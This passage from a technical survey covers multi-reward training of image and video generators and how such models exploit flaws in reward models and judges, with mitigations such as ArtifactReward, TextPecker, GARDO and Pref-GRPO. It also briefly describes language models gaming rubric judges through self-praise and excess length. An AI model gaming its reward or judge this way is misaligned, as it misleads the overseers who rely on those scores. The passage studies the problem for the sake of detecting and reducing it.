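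Xu and colleagues compared the rule directly with ordinary DPO on a video model, CogVideoX-5B, using about 5,000 pairs for each. Ordinary DPO chose pairs by total score, and 28% of its pairs broke the rule. VisionReward then scored the trained models' videos:

| Training | Match with prompt | Quality | Motion | Physics | Preservation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.733 | 0.660 | 0.053 | 0.344 | 0.653 | 4.303 |
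| Ordinary DPO | 1.697 | 0.680 | 0.034 | 0.356 | 0.741 | 4.515 |
| DPO with the MPO rule | 1.766 | 0.688 | 0.042 | 0.356 | 0.721 | 4.573 |

Ordinary DPO made the videos match their prompts less well, and the rule prevented this. The rule did not fully prevent a decline in motion, even though the preferred video in every training pair had a motion score at least as high as the other's. The overall difference between the two methods is small, and VisionReward both selected the pairs and judged the results.

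Stricter rules lowered the overall score. It fell to 4.539 when Xu and colleagues required the preferred video to be at least as good on every sub-dimension, and to 4.514, the same as ordinary DPO, when they required this for every question. To collect enough pairs under the stricter rules, they had to accept smaller differences in total score, which probably made the pairs less informative.

### A separate target for each prompt

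Ba and colleagues argue that weighted sums fail because they apply one target to all prompts. They start from methods that train the image model by minimizing

loss = C − (w_1 R_1 + … + w_M R_M)

where C is a constant meant to represent the highest reachable reward. But the highest reward that a good picture can reach depends on the prompt. It might be 0.9 for a crowded market and 0.7 for an empty field in fog. If C is 0.9, a perfect picture of the field still has a loss of 0.2, and the model can reduce it only by exploiting errors in the reward models. Changing the weights does not help, because the target remains the same for every prompt.

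This account overstates the role of the constant C, which disappears when the loss is differentiated. Setting C to 0.7 would not change the training updates. The underlying problem is that training on this loss always pushes toward a higher reward, even when a prompt allows no real improvement. GRPO compares images only within a prompt, but it also keeps reinforcing whichever images score above average.

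Ba and colleagues replace the constant with a target the model has already reached. For each prompt, they generate 50 images with the original model and find the Pareto front, the set of images that no other image beats. One image beats another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. For example, suppose four images have alignment and appeal scores of (0.9, 0.4), (0.7, 0.7), (0.4, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.5). The second beats the fourth on both scores, so only the first three are on the front.

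During training, optimal transport matches the rewards of new images with points on the front so that the total squared distance between them is small. The training loss is based on this distance, so each image moves towards a nearby trade-off instead of one fixed compromise.

The researchers trained a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with four rewards: ICT and CLIP for alignment, and HP and HPS for quality and human preference. The figures are the percentages of images that beat the original model's image on each reward, and on several at once:

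| Training | ICT | CLIP | HP | HPS | Both ICT and HP | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP only | 52.5 | 44.3 | 90.3 | 57.3 | 36.2 | 13.7 |
| Sum with equal weights | 51.1 | 47.4 | 52.1 | 83.0 | 26.6 | 12.7 |
| Sum with four times the weight on ICT and HP | 52.0 | 44.1 | 57.2 | 79.9 | 29.5 | 12.4 |
| Pareto fronts | 56.4 | 43.6 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 48.0 | 17.1 |

HPS dominated both weighted sums, even when its weight was a quarter of the weight on ICT and HP. Its spread was much narrower than that of ICT, so spread alone does not determine which reward dominates; some rewards are easier to raise than others.

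The Pareto method did best on the two combined measures, though it lowered the CLIP score more often than not. Part of its advantage comes from a separate process in which GPT-4o inspected the images every 100 training steps and removed HPS and then CLIP when it saw signs of damage. Training therefore finished with only ICT and HP, whereas the weighted sums kept all four rewards. Without optimal transport, the share of images that improved on both ICT and HP fell from 48.0% to 18.2%, so the optimal transport matching also seems to help.

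Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the Pareto method to the original model 76% of the time, to a weighted sum 80% of the time, and to training on HP alone 61% of the time. Training on this single reward therefore came closer to the Pareto method than training on a weighted sum of four rewards.

### Choosing the trade-off after training

All these methods fix the trade-off during training. *Rewarded soups* (2023) introduced a way to postpone the choice. A developer trains one copy of the model on each reward and then averages their parameters:

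θ = λ θ_1 + (1 − λ) θ_2

Changing λ gives a different compromise without further training. The drawback is that every additional reward requires another trained model.

*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes the desired trade-off between rewards as an input. For each prompt, the method draws random weights ω_1 to ω_M that add up to 1 and gives them to the model along with the prompt. It then scores a group of images, normalizes each reward within the group, and uses the same weights to combine one loss per reward. The model learns to make different pictures for different weights, so a user can later set the weights with a slider. With two rewards, the method added 0.7 minutes to a 17.3-minute training epoch.

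ParetoSlider tests its method on photorealism and sketch style, using scores not used in training. One measure is hypervolume, which is larger when a set of trade-offs reaches higher values on both rewards. ParetoSlider scored 0.024, compared with 0.011 for rewriting the prompt, 0.010 for rewarded soups, and 0.007 for separately trained models with fixed weights. These results may not carry over to alignment and appeal, which can often improve together. Photorealism and sketch style conflict unusually directly, since a picture can hardly be both a photograph and a pencil sketch.

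Golan and colleagues also found that adding the raw rewards first made the model jump from one style to the other, with no real blend in between. They attribute the smoother result to combining the losses instead of the rewards. But each loss is linear in its reward's clipped advantage, so combining the losses has the same effect as averaging the clipped advantages. This is essentially the remedy from Multi-GRPO, with weights that vary from prompt to prompt.

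*MIRO* (2025) pretrains the model on images together with their reward scores. The user can then raise or lower the weight of each reward when generating an image. GenEval scores were highest with an aesthetic weight of 0.625.

Developers still average parameters, now also to combine models that each balance several rewards. Ban and colleagues averaged two versions of FLUX.2-dev that they had trained with different reward recipes. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge, the two versions beat the original model 64.2% and 63.5% of the time, and their average beat it 66.0% of the time. An average of two checkpoints from the same run beat it 64.4% of the time. Averaging the two versions helped more when PickScore was the preference reward, raising the win rate from 58.1% and 57.1% for the separate versions to 62.6%.

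Ba and colleagues found no such benefit when they averaged models trained on one reward each. The averaged models improved both ICT and HP in only 25 to 27% of images. These figures warrant some caution, because one average excluded the HPS-trained model and still beat the original on HPS 83% of the time, although the two models it combined did so only 49% and 57% of the time.

### What production systems do

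Reports on large image models tend to describe simpler rules. In *JoyAI-Image*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a model from the Chinese retailer JD that generates and edits images. After pretraining and fine-tuning, they train it with Flow-GRPO on two rewards, one for aesthetics and one for the match between text and image. Their formula normalizes a single reward R, which suggests that they combine the two scores first. They say using both gives a more balanced target, but their account of this stage doesn't include the weights or a comparison with either reward alone.

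*Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) averages four rewards, each scaled to the range from 0 to 1: HPSv2, UnifiedReward, text accuracy, and Flow-GRPO's object-detector reward. Rewards with the same range can still differ in spread, as the PickScore example shows. The choice of rewards also gives image quality half the weight in the average, because two of the four measure it.

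Like the WeLM-Image team, Ban and colleagues adapt the mix of rewards to the prompt, but they do it by turning one reward on or off. They weight three rewards equally: one for preference, one for including requested content and one for avoiding unwanted additions. The third, called the constraint reward, applies only if Gemini has labelled the prompt as strict. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may welcome flowers beside it, but someone who asks for a minimalist logo probably does not want flowers added.

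They also use detectors for specific faults, such as garbled text that nobody requested. If a detector finds a fault, it cancels any positive preference reward:

new preference reward = z − max(z, 0)

where z is the normalized preference reward. An image with z = 1.5 drops to 0, while one with z = −0.5 keeps its score. Avoiding the fault earns nothing, so the model cannot raise its reward just by satisfying the detector. With this rule, the judge preferred the trained model to the original 63.5% of the time. When Ban and colleagues added the detectors' verdicts to the sum as another reward, the figure was 52.6%.

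### Alignment, appeal and who sets the weights

Training on alignment alone can make pictures less appealing, though the effect may be negligible at first. When Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen 3.4% after 200 steps, while HPS and HP had fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3%, but HPS was down 2.8% and HP was down 4.4%.

Ban and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of separate and combined rewards. The figures show how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained FLUX.2-dev to the original, using either their own preference model or PickScore:

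| Rewards used in training | With Arena's preference model (%) | With PickScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Requested content only | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 |
| Both | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| Both, with the constraint reward on all prompts | 60.5 | 52.0 |
| Both, with the constraint reward on strict prompts only | 64.2 | 58.1 |

Training only on requested content made the pictures worse overall, with washed-out detail, and training only on preference brought no clear gain. Training on both rewards beat the original model, so a good combination can achieve more than either reward alone. These figures come from single training runs, and the researchers chose the best of five checkpoints using the same prompts on which they report results. But people also preferred the trained model in blind comparisons on Arena's public leaderboard, where the version in the last row, trained with Arena's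 preference model, raised the rating from 1133 to 1190.

The best mixture also depends on the image model. Training Ideogram-4 with the preference and content rewards, plus one for legible text, produced a model that Gemini preferred to the original only 40% of the time. Adding the constraint reward for strict prompts raised this to 55%.

Combining attribute scores requires deciding how much each attribute counts. VisionReward learns its weights from people's past choices, so the majority's taste determines them. Equal weights still reflect the developer's choices about which rewards to include and how many of them measure the same thing. Ban and colleagues use a language model to classify whether a user wants exactly what the prompt describes. When two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves, their labels matched the model's on 89.5% of these yes-or-no decisions.

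*Rewarded soups* presents adjustable weights as a way to serve diverse opinions and limit the "cultural hegemony of a few individuals". ParetoSlider and MIRO come closer to that goal by letting each user decide how to balance the rewards, but the developer still chooses which rewards are available.

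## How image models exploit detailed rewards

Even when a developer combines attribute scores carefully, the total is only an estimate of a picture's quality. Training makes the model produce more pictures with high totals, including those that score well only because the reward omits or mismeasures something.

### A rising reward and a falling value

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, distinguish the true reward, which measures what people want, from the proxy, which is what training measures. They call the pair hackable if some change to the model could raise the proxy and lower the true reward. With J as a model's average reward, the condition is

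J_proxy(new) > J_proxy(old) and J_true(new) < J_true(old)

Suppose that a picture's true value is half prompt alignment and half realism, but the reward covers only alignment. Training then raises alignment by 0.2 and lowers realism by 0.4:

| | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Realism | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Reward (alignment only) | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
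| True value | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

If realism had fallen by only 0.1, the true value would have risen by 0.05 and the training would have been worthwhile. A drop in one attribute is therefore not enough to show hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as occurring only when the trained model's true reward falls below the original model's. Nobody can measure a picture's true reward directly, so researchers rely on human comparisons or on judges they did not use in training.

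Skalse and colleagues also ask when a reward can safely leave something out. In their example, a robot cleans three rooms that matter equally. Rewarding it for only two of them is safe, but rewarding it only for the attic is not, because a clean attic would then earn more reward than a clean bedroom and kitchen. In this simple setting, the omitted details must together matter no more than any single detail included. For the set of all stochastic policies, they prove that a proxy is completely safe only if it is constant or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Any other proxy can be hacked, though the proof doesn't show that training will find a way to do so.

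### What four rewards did to Janus-Pro

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for hacking in an image model. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model that builds images token by token, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- HPS, a model of overall human preference
- an object detector, Grounding DINO
- ORM, a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
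- HPS and the detector together

The researchers tracked eight automatic measures during training. Training on the detector or the ORM raised that reward's own score, but measures of preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores while measures of object accuracy and prompt alignment fell, and the run's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier but smaller gains.

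HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and adding the detector did not fix this. The detector and ORM produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects, somewhat like the pale backgrounds of the Flow-GRPO model trained without a KL penalty. Under all four rewards, the model drew distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and objects that blended into each other, including a human body merged with a bear's head.

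To find out why no reward prevented these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible artifacts. They counted how often each reward scored the clean image higher, with ties worth half a point:

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
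| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward (their remedy) | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Rewards with similar accuracies can have different weaknesses. HPS always scored one image in a pair higher, but its accuracy was close to chance. The detector tied on 71% of pairs and was right on 78% of the rest. When two images tie, GRPO does not discourage the one with a defect, such as a melted racket.

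Hong and colleagues describe artifacts as a loophole that the model exploits, but their measurements more clearly show that training failed to remove artifacts. On EvalAlign, a benchmark that checks whether images are faithful to reality, the original model scored 0.764 and the four trained models scored between 0.756 and 0.784, so many of the distortions were probably present before training.

### A separate reward for artifacts

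ArtifactReward is an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a carefully worded question. The first version simply asked whether the image had artifacts that looked unrealistic. An automatic procedure tested the question on about 200 labelled images, collected the ones it got wrong, had a language model analyse the errors and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. One resulting question names irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is

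R = P(no) / ( P(yes) + P(no) )

where "no" means that the image has no artifacts. Hong and colleagues do not say whether the test pairs were separate from the images used to refine the question, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be somewhat optimistic.

They then added ArtifactReward to each of the four training rewards. The benchmark is WISE, whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For example, the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o scores the images, and the overall score is weighted 70% for consistency with the prompt, 20% for realism and 10% for aesthetics.

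| Reward for training Janus-Pro 1B | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.329 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.382 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.370 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.396 |
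| HPS + detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.379 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.401 |

ArtifactReward raised realism and the overall score in every case. It lowered the aesthetic score only where HPS was part of the reward, which fits Hong and colleagues' explanation that the model stopped producing exaggerated colours.

The table also complicates their account of hacking, because every reward improved all three scores over the original model, even without ArtifactReward. Under the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*, the small model shows no hacking on this benchmark.

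*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports results for the larger model, Janus-Pro 7B. Training with HPS alone raised its aesthetics score from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. The overall score fell from 0.469 to 0.451. Adding the detector to HPS brought the overall score up to 0.516, well above the score with either reward alone. Mixing the rewards prevented the overall loss but did not eliminate the artifacts or the garish colours.

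Adding ArtifactReward to that mixture raised the overall score only slightly, to 0.523, while aesthetics fell from 0.676 to 0.588. If the three scores had equal weight, the model would have scored slightly worse overall. Automatic judges produced all these benchmark scores, so it is uncertain how people would judge the trade-off.

### Are detailed rewards harder to exploit?

The case for detailed rewards is that one trick rarely satisfies many criteria. Brighter colours may raise an overall preference score, but they do not correct the number of cups or the spelling on a sign. If colour is one of ten equally weighted criteria on a checklist, brighter colours can add at most a tenth of the total reward.

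The argument against detailed rewards is that they penalize only the faults on their list, however long it is. Each extra judge also adds its own errors, which the model can exploit.

The rule from the cleaning robot example is useful here because it depends on what the reward covers, not on how finely the reward is divided. Suppose again that alignment and realism each make up half of a picture's value. Splitting alignment into ten questions makes each worth 0.05, while realism, which the reward still ignores, is worth 0.5. The model could gain one more correct answer, lose all realism, and still get a higher reward. More questions about alignment give GRPO more differences to learn from, but they don't protect realism.

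Kao and colleagues found evidence in favour of detailed criteria when they compared HPSv3 with rules derived from its preference data. One prompt described a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps, the HPSv3-trained model added a person nobody had requested and still got a high HPSv3 score, while the rule-trained model kept to the requested objects. This is only one image, but the benchmark scores for style also favour the rules. On the short prompts of UniGenBench++, training with HPSv3 lowered the style score from 87.6 to 81.2, while training with the rules raised it to 90.0. On long prompts, both lowered the score from 91.7, HPSv3 to 82.7 and the rules to 90.7.

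Combining more rewards does not help if they share a bias. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the sum of four preference rewards: PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. A Gemini judge preferred the result to the original model only 38.2% of the time, compared with 52.2% for training on PickScore alone. The researchers conclude that all four rewards favor attractive pictures and that summing them amplified this bias.

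Combining PickScore with a checklist written for each prompt worked better. People preferred the resulting model to the original in 55.9% of comparisons and to the four-reward model in 70.2%. The two mixtures also used different aggregation rules, but this probably explains little of the gap between them. When the researchers tested both rules on PickScore and the checklist, the better one won only 51.3% of the time. The checklist seems to help because it catches faults that PickScore misses.

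To test whether the checklist needs to be specific, the same study replaced it with the same 15 general questions for every prompt. This lowered the win rate against the full method by 3.4 percentage points, which favours detailed criteria, though the effect is small.

Human raters have also noticed the damage from narrow rewards. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), they found that training on a text-reading reward improved text alignment but made images less attractive. Training on PickScore made images more attractive but lowered their quality.

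### Faults that the list leaves out or underprices

Even a broad, carefully built reward leaves gaps. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the FLUX.2-dev model trained on their preference, checklist and constraint rewards, and found two recurring faults. The model added garbled writing where the prompt requested no text, for instance on a napkin. It also tended to produce photographic images when the prompt named another style, such as the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow.

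The two faults have different causes. The checklist could miss unrequested writing because its questions covered only what the prompt mentioned or implied. It did cover style, but it averaged 18 questions per prompt, so one failure typically lowered the score by only about 0.06. A more photographic look could easily raise the preference model's score by more than that. Checking for a fault therefore isn't enough if the penalty is smaller than the reward the image model gains from it.

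Text rewards often fail to penalize extra writing in an image. Under the Flow-GRPO text reward that Zhang and Liu examined, an image that reads "Cup Sale Today" still earns full marks despite the extra words. Ban and colleagues' text reward for Ideogram-4 also ignores extra writing, and it skips prompts that request no text. *WeLM-Image* addresses this problem by penalizing any visible writing when the prompt is labelled as incompatible with text.

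A list derived from human choices can also include criteria that work against accuracy. One of Kao and colleagues' learned rules, with a weight of 0.76, favours composition and atmosphere over "text fidelity or object counts" when the picture looks much better overall. A rule against omitting requested objects to make a scene more attractive has a weight of 0.02. The weights are hard to compare because the rules overlap, but the first rule explicitly rewards some images with errors that fine-grained feedback is supposed to prevent.

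### Questions that reward the wrong thing

A criterion about the right subject can still be badly worded. One of Ban and colleagues' prompts asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A model trained on preference and a checklist also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that such extra objects make the requested concepts easier for the judge to recognize. A question about whether toys are visible would reward the horse, but a question about whether they appear only as steam would not.

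Wording that is too broad causes the opposite problem. For strict prompts, Ban and colleagues' check for unwanted additions includes a question on whether the image is free of prominent unrequested objects, scenery or decoration. When they applied this check to every prompt, one picture lost its harmless background details and ended up with a flat white background, which is the safest way to satisfy the question.

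The rules for scoring answers matter too. If an object is missing from the image, *Arena-T2I Hard*, like *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, counts every question about it as failed. A model trained without this rule won 45.8% of comparisons with one trained with it, the largest drop in the paper's tests of checklist design.

Some apparent flaws are harmless. Kao and colleagues tell their judge to answer "yes" when a rule mentions something that the prompt does not. This inflates the reward, but it should do so equally for every image of that prompt and therefore cancel out when the advantages are computed.

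### Judges that read what should be there

Models that read text in images learn to recover words from blurred or partly hidden writing, so they may read a malformed letter as the correct one. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this inflates the usual edit-distance reward. If the "p" in "Cup Sale" is missing a stroke but the model still outputs "Cup Sale", the image gets the full reward of 1.

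In one test, existing models had to count the malformed characters in generated images, and answers within roughly 30 to 40% of the true number were accepted. On English text, GPT-5 was correct for 15% of the images that had such characters, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 8%, Qwen3-VL-8B for 2%, and PP-OCRv5, a dedicated text reader, for 0%. After fine-tuning on images with labelled character defects, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 97%.

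Their replacement reward gives equal weight to the match between words and the shape of the letters. The shape score is

S = max( 1 − 5 × N_bad / N_all, 0 )

where N_bad is the number of malformed characters and N_all is the number of characters in the image. One bad letter out of seven lowers it to 0.29. The score for matching words also deducts points for missing or surplus words, so adding "Today" to the sign is no longer free.

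Zhu and colleagues trained three image models with an ordinary text reader and with TextPecker. The table shows the average share of malformed characters, calculated from their quality scores:

| Model and language | Before training (%) | Ordinary text reader (%) | TextPecker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, English | 32.9 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, English | 32.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
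| Qwen-Image, English | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 6.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Training with the ordinary reader's reward removed most of the malformed letters from the two weaker models' images, even though the reader cannot reliably identify such letters. It often misreads badly broken letters, which lowers the reward, so only subtler defects go unpenalized. Missing these defects therefore limited the improvement but did not make the letters worse. TextPecker also measured these results, which may exaggerate its advantage.

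Vision-language judges can miss the same errors even when different developers trained them. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared single images from a model trained with reinforcement learning against the original model's best of 16 images, as chosen by a vision-language model. On prompts about position, people put the trained model ahead by 37 and 39 percentage points in two checks. Its lead was only 6.3 and 10.1 points according to one vision-language judge, and 16.5 points in both checks according to a second judge built on a different language model. Both judges passed many of the incorrect images that the selecting model had mistaken for correct ones. A second automatic judge can therefore miss much of the exploitation that people would notice.

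### Telling the errors apart

The remedy depends on whether the list, the wording or the judge is at fault. A developer can find out by having people answer the same questions as the judge and then rate the picture as a whole. For "two red cups left of a blue bowl", the three errors might look like this:

| Source of the error | Example | What people find |
|---|---|---|
| List | A cup has a melted handle, and no question covers it | The judge's answers are right, but the picture is bad |
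| Wording | "Are there two red cups?" gets a yes for five red cups | The answer is literally right, but the question misses the intention |
| Judge | The judge calls an orange cup red | The answer is wrong |

Research on language models already makes part of this distinction. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family regrade the output every 20 training steps, and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as satisfied. A rising share suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds biases to judges to study how those biases lead to hacking. Known exploits for text include self-praise and unnecessary length.

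A better judge solves only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), stronger judges wrongly credited far fewer criteria but still made some of these errors. When the list of criteria left out important faults, even strong judges using it preferred the trained language model, while judges without a list preferred the original model. The same can happen with images. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on requested content alone, the washed-out detail violated none of the listed criteria, so a more accurate judge with the same list would not have penalized it.

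## Keeping training from drifting towards the reward's errors

Better attributes and judges remove some of a reward's errors, but never all of them. Developers can also change the training method so the model has less opportunity to exploit the remaining errors.

### Staying close to the original model

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, start from a standard result about what training with this penalty aims for. The ideal trained model would produce image x with probability

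p(x) = p_original(x) × exp( R(x) / β ) / Z

where R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An image therefore needs more than a high reward to become common. The original model learned from real pictures, so it rarely produces the noisy, blurred signs that can satisfy a text reader, and the penalty helps to keep them rare.

The penalty treats correct but unusual pictures in the same way. Suppose the original model draws five cups 100 times as often as the four that the prompt requested. The ideal model draws four cups more often than five only if the reward for four is higher by more than β × ln 100, or about 4.6β. If β were 0.1, for example, the difference would have to exceed 0.46. Flow-GRPO's counting reward gives 1 for four cups and 0.75 for five, so the model would still draw five cups more often.

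He and colleagues observed this drawback when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw one to nine objects and then tested it on ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. After 2,000 training steps, it succeeded 28% of the time without a penalty and 9% with β at 0.04. Lowering β to 0.01 hardly reduced success on ten objects compared with no penalty, but accuracy on one to nine objects was 56% with this weaker penalty and 77% without it.

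Weakening the penalty too far brings back the original problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that as the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero, the ideal model produces only the image with the highest reward. They also point out that the penalty acts only on images the model still generates, so once a kind of image has disappeared from the samples, the penalty no longer pushes the model to bring it back.

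Early stopping is a cruder way to stay close to the original model. It relies on real improvement coming before exploitation, and it requires some signal other than the reward to show when to stop. When Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1 Dev on HPSv2 in *Pref-GRPO*, the images collapsed into severe oversaturation at around step 160, even though the reward kept rising. In Hong and colleagues' HPS run with Janus-Pro, the collapse began soon after step 1,200, so no fixed number of steps suits every run. Stopping early also keeps the model from learning skills that take longer. In Zhang and Liu's position run, most of the progress on prompts that the original model had never solved came in the second half of training.

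### Penalizing only suspicious images

GARDO assumes that most high rewards are deserved, so that only images with suspicious rewards need the penalty. To find them, He and colleagues compare each image's standing in the batch on the training reward with its standing on two other reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer:

U = (share of the batch it beats on the training reward) − (average share it beats on the other two)

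For example, a blurry shop sign with perfect lettering might beat 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 30% on ImageReward and 20% on aesthetics, which gives U = 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. Training starts by penalizing the 10% of images with the highest U. This share then grows or shrinks when the average disagreement leaves its recent range.

GARDO's second change is to periodically replace the frozen copy of the model that the penalty uses for comparison. The current model becomes the new copy whenever the two differ by a set amount, and after 100 updates at the latest. The penalty then limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it can eventually get from the original. This lets the model learn things the original could not do, but errors that the first check misses can also accumulate.

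GARDO also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so good images that differ from the others count for more. It leaves the advantages of below-average images unchanged, so it does not reward bad images for being unusual.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on the GenEval reward. "No division" means the advantage formula leaves out the standard deviation.

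| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| No penalty, no division | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every image, no division | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity step | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

The ordinary penalty best preserved the HPSv3 and PickScore scores but slowed learning. Since the released Flow-GRPO model reached 0.95 with a penalty, its main drawback may be longer training. GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty and avoided most of the drop in both scores, though they still ended slightly below the original model's. The results were better with text accuracy as the reward. After 600 steps, GARDO reached 0.92, compared with 0.93 without a penalty, and HPSv3 stayed at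 the original level.

He and colleagues also list ImageReward and the aesthetic score among their unseen measures. Training does not maximize either, but GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalize, so they are not fully independent checks. The method also depends on these two models detecting faults that the training reward misses. In Hong and colleagues' test, an aesthetic score was higher for the flawed image more often than for the clean one, so GARDO may let many artifacts through. The extra scoring adds little overhead for images, but He and colleagues are unsure whether the approach will scale to video.

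### When tiny differences become large advantages

Wang and colleagues attribute drift to the way GRPO turns scores into advantages. When they trained FLUX.1 Dev on UnifiedReward, the scores rose steadily while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. They argue that reward models give similar images almost the same score, so dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation magnifies noise. The same can happen when several rewards are normalized separately.

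Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, give a clear example with two groups of CLIP scores:

| Image | Scores further apart | Nearly equal scores | Advantage in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.360 | 0.366 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.370 | 0.367 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.380 | 0.368 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.390 | 0.369 | +1.34 |

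The differences in the second group are a tenth as large and may be noise, but they have the same effect on training. If the reward model slightly favours darker pictures, this bias can determine the ranking in many groups.

Pref-GRPO replaces the score with a win rate. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group, and the reward of image i is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

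w_i = (number of images that i beats) / (G − 1)

If D beats everything, C beats two images and B beats one, the win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Wang and colleagues argue that this wider spread makes the advantages more reliable. But GRPO still normalizes the win rates, and the advantages come out as ±1.34 and ±0.45, the same as before. A meaningless ranking can therefore still produce large advantages, though win rates do limit the influence of extreme scores. If D had scored 0.390 in the second group, its ordinary advantage would have been 1.73, while its win rate would still have given 1.34.

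Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on UniGenBench, their own benchmark. It has 600 prompts, each with one to five points to check, and covers ten dimensions such as style, grammar and logical reasoning. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each image satisfied its points. They generated the training prompts by the same procedure as the test prompts but kept the two sets separate.

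| Reward for training FLUX.1 Dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 |

The largest gains over UnifiedReward scores were in legible text, from 34.4 to 47.1, and logical reasoning, from 32.1 to 44.1.

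The fourth row isolates one of Pref-GRPO's two changes. It uses the same UnifiedReward scores as the row above but converts them into win rates. In the published examples, this conversion alone greatly reduced the dark drift, which supports Wang and colleagues' view that the training objective matters. But it accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained on UniGenBench. The rest came with the second change, a different judge called UnifiedReward-Think, which compares two images directly.

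The GARDO experiments also suggest that division by the standard deviation is only part of the problem. Omitting it raised HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91, still far below the original 9.70. But the training reward came from an object detector, and omitting the division may have a larger effect with preference models, whose scores lie closer together.

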